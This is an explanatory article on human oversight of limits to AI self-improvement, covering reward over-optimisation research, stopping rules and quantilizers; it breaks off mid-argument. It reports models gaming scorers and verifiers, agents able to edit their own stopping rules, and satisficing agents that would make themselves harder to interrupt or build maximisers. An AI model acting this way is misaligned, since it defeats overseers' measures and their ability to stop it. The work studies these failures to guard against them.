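# Human oversight of limits on AI self-improvement

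## What self-improvement is and what it means to limit it

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means an AI system doing work that makes itself or its successor more capable. When each improved system builds the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

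Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Good's passage and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Nothing like Good's machine exists, but a handful of companies use their own models to do a growing part of their research. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, by May 2026 Claude, the language model of the American developer Anthropic, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its production systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of AI research, though, and Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

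People disagree about whether the remaining distance is short. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI systems generating better and better AI by themselves is nonsense, because a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain traces the dispute to a disagreement about what today's models can do. He says some people see them as pattern-matchers that cannot make the necessary conceptual leaps, while others think they contain enough human ideas to prototype and test unfamiliar designs quickly. Zittrain distrusts anyone who offers a firm timetable.

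A limit on self-improvement applies to a process that is partly under way and whose end state nobody has seen. One can ask what any such limit restricts, how anyone knows that the process has reached it, who or what enforces it, and whether it held.

### One turn of the loop

An experiment Anthropic published in 2026 shows most of the steps in one round of improvement. The company had copies of Claude work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

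1. Someone sets a goal. Anthropic's researchers chose the problem. This is still the normal arrangement: according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government guide from November 2026, people set the research priorities even in projects where AI systems propose and test their own ideas.
2. A person or a system proposes a change, such as a new training method or a different mix of data. Nine copies of Claude did this over five days and designed the individual experiments themselves, as @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026), a Japanese explainer, describes. People can leave this step alone entirely.
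3. The system builds the change and runs it. AI agents already write the code, run the experiments and repair the research infrastructure, and what people decide here is mostly how much computing time and access the agents get.
4. A scorer, meaning the program or model that grades a proposed improvement, returns a number or a verdict. Anthropic's researchers had set up the grading beforehand. The human decision at this step comes early, and once the scorer runs nobody has to look at each result.
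5. Someone accepts or rejects the change. A person can review every one, or let the score decide and audit the outcome later. The AI Security Institute reports that people still judge which results to pursue.
6. The improved system enters the next turn and does the work that its predecessor did. People decide whether to let it.

Anthropic's experiment did not reach the sixth step. The copies of Claude did not redesign the architecture, training objective or training system of a leading model, so @IT does not call it RSI in the full sense. The result was still strong. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, and the agents came close to solving the problem in about 800 cumulative hours. But the experiment covered only one problem, with grading that people had prepared, so it provides evidence about steps two to four and little evidence of whether a model could have picked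 the problem.

A second case is closer to a repeating loop. Live Science describes a system named A-Evolve-Training, whose task was to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to change how it approached the next experiments. The model's test scores rose modestly. By this account, the lessons of earlier experiments carried over from round to round, but the improved model did not take over the research.

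Bad measurement, weak security or a misaligned system can break the loop at any stage, so the blogger kenhuangus counts an oversight gate as a working part of it. Zittrain sees a harder problem in step four, where somebody has to define "better" and people might ask each new system to refine that definition too. After a few generations, the systems could differ greatly from anything the first researchers had in mind.

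### Three processes under one name

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that their vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) doesn't distinguish between very different ambitions. The term "self-improvement" refers to at least three processes.

In the first, a system revises its own output or its own program. A model may draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, but the gain disappears when the task ends. Revisions last longer when they change the harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and control code. Coding agents that edit their own programs are an example of this first kind. How much a system gains depends heavily on outside feedback. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models mostly cannot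 correct their own reasoning without such feedback. They also cite a benchmark on which procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

The second process is training on data that the model produced. In a well-known method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, is trained on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and repeats the process. This gain stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some later versions also let the model grade its own answers. This reduces the need for outside feedback, but if the grading is too lenient, the model can learn to produce poor answers that get high grades.

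In the third process, AI does the research for its successor by proposing hypotheses, running experiments, and finding better algorithms. The improvement compounds across systems instead of within one. This process is closest to what Good described and worries governments and developers most.

Chen and colleagues sort the papers along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use (393 papers), the model through training (340), the scorer (318) or the research process (139). The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how far the loop is closed. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal is automatic, and people audit outcomes and control release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

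Nearly all the surveyed work falls in the middle of the grid, with people auditing an automatic signal. Most of it is also what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed external standard. In open-ended RSI, the system changes the standard too. Almost none of the work involves a closed loop that rewrites its own scorer, which is where the survey says the safety stakes are greatest. This gap is weak evidence about what happens in practice, because the survey covers work inside the leading companies only through what they publish, and its sample came from keyword searches whose results were classified by one person.

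In the work surveyed, researchers have demonstrated the strongest self-improvement where results can be scored most reliably. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable scorers, and a model's unaided judgment of its own work is the least reliable. Models improve readily at mathematics and code because a machine can check the answers. No such checker exists for choosing a research direction, which may be why people still do it.

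### What developers mean by RSI

The leading companies do not agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, found in September 2026 that some use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Anthropic's published definition is strict: an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that RSI was already beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, which is consistent with that definition only if the term has two meanings. OpenAI leans toward the broader meaning. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company's chief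 scientist described RSI as AI systems that increasingly help improve the systems that follow them. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, but that the process was not yet fully automatic.

The terms are least confusing when "RSI" means the broad process, in which each improved system does work on the next, and "full RSI" means that process with no person directing it. OpenAI has written of "aligned, full RSI", a goal it says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

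The definition of RSI matters when someone proposes a rule, because a ban on RSI in the broad sense would outlaw what every leading developer does now. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped make iron and railways carried the material for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. The essay supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but opposes banning weak recursion, partly because safety work such as monitoring agents now relies on AI too. It also doubts that a recent measurement of faster progress at Anthropic shows anything stronger than weak recursion, since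 the speed-up was on well-specified tasks and people probably did most of the specifying.

That argument is persuasive against a blanket ban, but it is less helpful for deciding where to set a limit, because weak recursion could gradually become strong recursion. The AI Security Institute observes that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next.

*Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements. By that standard, a model that tidies a training script is doing routine development, while one that finds a better training method, and whose stronger successor finds the next, is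 engaged in RSI. The definition depends heavily on the word "meaningfully" but gives no figure for it. IST's launch statement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute, Jackson takes up the same problem of how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The Institute expects RSI to arrive through compounding gains in models, tools and the software that connects agents, rather than through a single breakthrough. The same model might then be routine in one configuration, as a coding assistant, but need much closer watching in another, where it can also train, test and install its replacement.

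### Four kinds of limit

A limit is a stated bound on self-improvement, and it can bound four different things.

A limit on level sets how capable a system may become before its developer must respond. For example, a rule might require training to halt once a model can break into a well-defended computer network unaided. Developers often write such limits as thresholds that require a stated response.

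A rate limit restricts how soon one improvement may follow another, but not how large each may be. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days between training a model and using it to train the next, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the most advanced models, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

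A limit on resources caps what an AI can use to improve itself. Chen and colleagues describe a test, the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which a model must develop an agent system in a sealed computing environment within a fixed time limit.

A limit on scope restricts which parts a system may change or which work it may do. The survey's example is SHARP, a design for financial trading agents that can revise only a written set of rules, which people can read, compare with the previous version and roll back. Anthropic announced a different kind of limit in its June documentation for two new models, quoted by Willison (2026). It is taking measures to make Claude less effective when outside users ask for help building frontier language models, for example with designing the chips that train them.

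The four kinds of limit differ in how easy they are to check. Days and computing hours are simple to count for someone with access to the records. Capability is much harder to measure, although it is usually what people are worried about. Nobody knows how to write a limit on the level of capability, so people often limit rate or resources instead.

The rate of improvement also matters in its own right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why in terms of a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, whatever its starting size. Neither term has an agreed unit, so the formula cannot be used to decide when to stop.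 Knowing whether the gap is widening is not enough either, since a steady gap may already be unsafe and a widening one may still leave an adequate margin. But the formula does show that a slower pace could give people time to strengthen control, if they use it for that.

### Setting a target, stopping, and making the stop hold

Choosing a limit leaves three separate jobs, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

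The first job is to set a target, the result people want the process to reach. A machine can rarely measure the target directly, so the scorer uses a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. For example, a team that wants a model to write reliable software may reward it for passing a set of tests.

Even when the score is sound, people still have to decide when to stop. The survey reports a finding by a researcher named Lin on models training to write code, with a reward that accurately checked whether the program worked. The share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose, but continued training then made it collapse within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard techniques for keeping a model close to its earlier self did not prevent this. The usual solution is a stopping rule, a condition that people fix in advance and that ends the process when it is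 met. Chen and colleagues note that engineers who work with coding agents increasingly spend their effort specifying the goal, the checks and the stopping rule, and leave the individual steps to the agent.

A rule for stopping self-improvement also has to stay in force. In many agents the rule is part of the harness, which the agent may be able to edit, so it binds the system only while the system cannot or does not change it. The obvious remedy is to place the authority to stop outside the system. Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy executive, described two such arrangements in December 2026, according to Rediff. In one, outside evaluators work inside the company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. In the other, governments have the power to pause training or release. He also said that a waiting period would need some means of verification.

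A company can enforce a stop on its own work, but if its competitors continue, it may fall behind. Anthropic has said that it would slow or temporarily halt its development if its global competitors did the same in a way that others could verify.

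## When to stop training on an imperfect measure

Stopping a single training run is the smallest case of a limit on AI self-improvement. A team trains a model to raise its score on a proxy, an imperfect measure of what they want. Past some point, the model gets worse as its score rises, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. The engineers can easily end the run, but it is hard to know when to do so because the score they are watching is still rising.

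According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which bred and supplied more tails.

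### Why the gap grows

The rat catchers knew what they were doing, but a proxy can fail without any intent to cheat. The simplest reason is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward X plus some independent error Z, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment on the subject, give the true reward to expect from an answer with proxy score x̂:

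E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, an answer that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is really about 5 points better than average, and one that scores 20 points above average is about 10 points better. The shortfall grows from about 5 points to 10 because selecting the highest scores also selects the errors that inflate scores the most. This effect, known as regressional Goodhart, makes the proxy overstate the improvement but never makes the answers worse.

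The result gets worse only if the link between proxy and target breaks. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system beyond the range where the two were correlated. Longer answers may well be better across the examples a scorer learned from, so the scorer rewards length, and training then produces answers far longer than any of those examples. In causal Goodhart, optimisation raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the target. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates its scorer, as some coding agents have done. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak.

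### Measuring the peak

Tracing the rise and fall with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The researchers chose one with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

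They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each question, and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make answers that the proxy scores highly more likely.

To compare runs, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the original model gave it, then

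KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with the sum running over all possible answers. The KL is zero when the two models behave identically. If the new model always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in a hundred, the KL is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on the number of samples: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues set d equal to the square root of the KL and found that two simple curves fit the gold reward well:

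- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation increases the true reward at first, and β describes how quickly that gain erodes. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the true reward is d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = 2.

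| d | KL | Samples per question | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these values, 22,000 samples give no better answer than six do, and 24 million give no better answer than a single sample from the original model. The proxy score of the chosen answer increases with each row of the table.

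The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL for one method is little help in choosing one for another.

Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered surprisingly little. One with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring for self-improvement, since the more capable model did not peak sooner. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate a scorer.

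They also calculated the effect of people collecting fresh labels and training a new proxy during the run. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd log k to the final true reward. Fresh labels therefore postpone the decline, but they don't reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more optimisation extra data allows. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most KL that the run may use. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles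 the safe budget and raises the best achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. Their measurements fit this slow growth closely (R² = 0.992 in the main experiment) and clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The judge was a model, as in the 2022 experiment, and they have yet to test the law on human preferences or on a model whose weights they train.

The rise and fall is common, but an imperfect proxy does not always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount still ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model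 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits them when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the true reward.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Anyone who could see the true reward would stop training when it peaked. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop without seeing it. They used small artificial problems, such as an agent moving around a grid of at most 14 by 14 squares, and varied the problem size, the rewards and the strength of optimisation. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

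Their explanation treats an agent's behaviour as a point in space whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a behaviour lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. The true reward and the proxy are therefore two directions with an angle between them.

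Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid and has to slide along it, which turns the path away from the proxy's direction. Each new face turns it further. The path may eventually point more than 90 degrees away from the true reward, and every step after that lowers the true reward. More optimisation means more turns, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

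If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, a training path that has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction may be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward. Training is therefore safe while that sum is at most 90 degrees. In practice, this means measuring how much proxy reward is gained per unit of change in behaviour, and stopping when that rate falls below sin(θ) times its highest possible value. For θ = 30 degrees, sin(θ) is 0.5, so training stops once steps gain less than half as much proxy reward as the best possible step would.

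The rule guarantees that no true reward within θ of the proxy has begun to fall when the run ends. If the returns to training diminish steadily, no other stopping point on the same path does better in the worst case. In the experiments, the rule kept the true reward from falling every time.

Stopping early also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the problem. The rule ends the run as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

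The stopping rule depends on θ, the bound on the proxy's error. Setting θ too high stops training sooner than necessary but preserves the guarantee, while setting it too low can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. The method also needs to know how often the agent takes each action in each situation. They could calculate this exactly for their grids, but for large systems they could offer only approximations from sample runs, which may be noisy and resource-intensive. The rule therefore makes it easier to decide when to stop only if somebody has a good way of checking how wrong the proxy is.

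### Penalising distance instead

Developers commonly use an easier safeguard: they penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises E[U] − λ·KL, where U is the proxy reward, KL measures how far the model has moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the scorer is probably reliable near the behaviour it learned from, so the model should stay close to that behaviour.

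Gao and colleagues found that this KL penalty did not increase the true reward at a given KL. It made the run settle earlier, much as stopping early would, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The two results are compatible, since a run that settles early will beat one that goes far past the peak.

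A more serious objection is that a model can exploit a proxy while barely changing from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is possible when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much less rare than in a normal distribution. If a few bizarre answers each receive a score of ten million by mistake, a model that gives one of them once in a million tries, and otherwise behaves as before, adds 10 to its average score. Even if the original model gave such answers only once in 10²¹ tries, the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.00003. The proxy reward can grow without limit in this way while the KL shrinks towards zero and the model becomes no more useful than it was at the start.

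Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. In one test, they searched for strings of text with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

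So the heavy-tailed disaster was not an obvious danger with those scorers. But light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models are not independent of quality, and that features earning undeserved points are often ones people dislike. Their proof also does not show whether ordinary training would find the extreme policies it describes.

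El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise show that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that, in simulations with heavy-tailed proxies and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then declined. Replacing KL with higher-order Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance, gave a steadier relationship between proxy and gold reward. The choice of distance measure is therefore part of the safeguard, and someone has to make it before knowing how the errors are distributed.

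### Over-optimisation in recent training

Developers now train models on much more than predicted human preferences. One method gives the scorer a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained this way on medical questions improved on a separate, harder medical test until about step 240, when its test score peaked at 31.2 per cent. Its rubric score kept rising, to 72 per cent, but by step 600 its test score had fallen below its step-240 peak. In science, the test score fell 22 points from its peak. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

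The peak can also come very early. *Rubric Dropout* had hundreds of useful steps, but the legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) was losing accuracy at the first checkpoints. Its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL was still below 0.01, so a loose KL limit would not have stopped the run. By the end, on a set of 320 examples, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

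Models can game even automatically checked tasks, such as mathematics and code, because a checker enforces only what its programmers wrote into it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that asked for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the output sorted the given trains correctly. After training, models often passed by listing the direction of each train instead of finding the rule.

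*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the effect of a flawed checker by running an exact one alongside it. Over 150 steps of training against one flawed checker, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add citations, which the flawed checker did not penalise. Another kind of flaw did no harm. Rewarding only the final outcome, the safest-looking option, was too strict to be useful, because 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

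*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker before training starts, which means feeding it large numbers of odd inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. Developers can then fix the flaws they find, but fuzzing cannot show that none remain, so a training run still needs a stopping rule.

Recent proposals base the stopping rule on evidence other than the training score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting models beat those trained with an ordinary KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) monitors the model's results on separate tests and ends a run when they indicate over-optimisation. 98 per cent of its flags were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of healthy runs. A rule that stopped every run after a fixed share of its training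 raised far too many false alarms. However, *EvalStop* has so far worked only in simulation, and its users must already have tests that reflect what they want.

### When the model supplies its own measure

Self-improvement makes this requirement harder to meet. The easiest way to train a model on problems that people haven't solved is to let it grade itself. In one common version, the model answers the same problem many times and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, so no one has to know the right answer.

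Rewarding a model when its answers agree with each other works for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy rose, peaked and then collapsed, just as the reward the model gave itself jumped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model after such a collapse. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a physics problem about a spinning wheel. It received full marks because all its attempts agreed.

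*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that all such methods eventually collapse, however they are tuned, because they only strengthen what the model already believes. That may be too sweeping, since *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) prevented collapse by giving a suitably calculated bonus to rare answers. But keeping a model's answers varied does not make them correct, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that accuracy could still suffer after a fix for one cause of collapse. Stopping late can also do lasting damage. When the model's majority answer is wrong, the correct answer can disappear from its attempts early in training, and then even a perfect checker could not find it there. The team would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model, and would need some outside measure to choose which one.

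One alternative is to limit how hard a system optimises, as designs called quantilizers do. But every stopping method here relies on a trusted measure separate from the proxy, whether a gold model, a bound on the proxy's error or a set of held-out tests. Such a measure also becomes less reliable with use. For example, a team that runs many experiments and keeps whichever model does best on the held-out tests is optimising for those tests too.

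If each AI system builds the next, people could gradually lose the separate measure they use to check the proxy. Experts can provide that check only while they can tell good work from bad. Once they cannot, the natural substitute is another model, perhaps an earlier version of the one in training. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models' judgements are substantially correlated. If the judging model shared the proxy's mistakes, its scores would keep rising after real performance had peaked.

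## Targets that ask for enough instead of the most

A stopping rule ends an optimisation process from outside. Designers can also build the limit into the goal itself, by asking a system for enough of something instead of as much as possible. The idea goes back to a 1956 article by the economist Herbert Simon. As *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) summarises it, people often satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that meets an acceptable standard instead of searching exhaustively for the best one.

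A satisficing target for self-improvement might be "raise the score on this coding test to 90 per cent". The designer chooses the limit, and the scorer shows when the system has reached it. Nobody would need to enforce the limit if the system had no reason to continue past it.

### What a threshold leaves open

A system could meet a target of 90 per cent in many ways, including by becoming a better programmer or by finding a copy of the answers. The target alone gives no reason to prefer one way to another, so the choice depends on whatever tie-breaking rule the program happens to contain.

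A further problem is that a system may keep trying to make sure it has met its target. Suppose success counts as 1 if the score reaches 90 per cent and 0 otherwise, and the system maximises the expected value. It has no reason to aim for 95 per cent, but it does have reason to make success more certain. Even when it is 99 per cent sure of success, it can still gain by running the test again, acquiring spare computers or making itself harder to interrupt. Unless the goal also penalises such steps, the system will always have a reason to take more of them. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that has made enough paperclips but goes on obsessively counting them.

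Armstrong's own definition avoids this by requiring only that the expected result reach the threshold. An agent with a target of nine paperclips can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. But it could also meet that target with a plan that almost certainly produces nothing. One reader replied with the example of a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which passes because the expected result is ten.

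### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise form of satisficing in a 2016 workshop paper. Her design, the quantilizer, limits how far the system may depart from behaviour that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the method, which has four steps.

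1. Choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action under some trusted source of behaviour. It might record how likely a person would be to take each action.
2. Rank the actions by the utility function, which may be an imperfect proxy.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

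With q = 1, the system imitates the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions in the base.

The guarantee follows from the last two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that remain had a total probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the result as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

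E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's expected harm. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or how the proxy is wrong. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

Suppose an AI system proposes changes to its own training code, and the base is the set of changes engineers ordinarily make. One in 100,000 of these does serious hidden damage. With q = 1 per cent, the quantilizer keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring changes out of every 100,000 and draws one at random. In the worst case, the damaging change is among those 1,000, and the chance of drawing it is 1 in 1,000. If damaging changes score no better than others, the risk stays at 1 in 100,000.

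A quantilizer protects against some failures that a KL penalty does not prevent. In the example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a bizarre answer became 10¹⁵ times as likely while the KL barely changed. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent could make it at most 100 times as likely.

The bound on harm does not guarantee a good result overall, because the utility function may also miss benefits. Carey considers demonstrations whose hidden effects average no worse than −k, where no single action has a hidden benefit above c. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least

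E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where U is the proxy score. With k = 1, q = 1 per cent and no hidden benefits, true performance may fall 100 points short of the proxy. If hidden benefits can reach 10 points, the possible shortfall is 1,090. The demonstrations may have looked acceptable only because good side effects offset bad ones, and selection could keep the bad and discard the good. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

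### A hundred changes in a row

Self-improvement takes many decisions, so the risk accumulates. If the chance of serious damage from each self-modification is at most 1 in 1,000, the bound over 100 of them is 10 per cent. Engineers who made 100 ordinary changes would run a risk of about 0.1 per cent. Keeping the top 10 per cent of changes instead of the top 1 per cent would lower the system's bound to 1 per cent, but would also make it less selective. *Embedded Agency* warns that it is tempting to keep a smaller share, because performance seems to improve as the risk grows, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

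The 10 per cent figure also assumes that the base risk of each change stays at 1 in 100,000 regardless of earlier changes. Two modifications may be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one removes a log and the other relies on somebody reading it. A quantilizer that makes 100 separate choices could make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the base would, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against harmful combinations.

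Quantilizing once over complete plans of 100 changes would restore the factor of 100. But the designer would need a trusted distribution of whole plans, and the system would have to commit to a plan before seeing how the early changes turned out. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents that act over many steps. Their threshold is fixed in advance, though, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adapt the threshold itself.

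### Building a maximiser to do the job

Armstrong's 2011 essay raised an objection that is particularly serious for self-improvement. A system that can rewrite itself or build other systems has an easy way to reach a modest target, which is to create a maximiser with the same utility function U. Other things being equal,

E[U | the agent is a maximiser] ≥ E[U | the agent is a satisficer],

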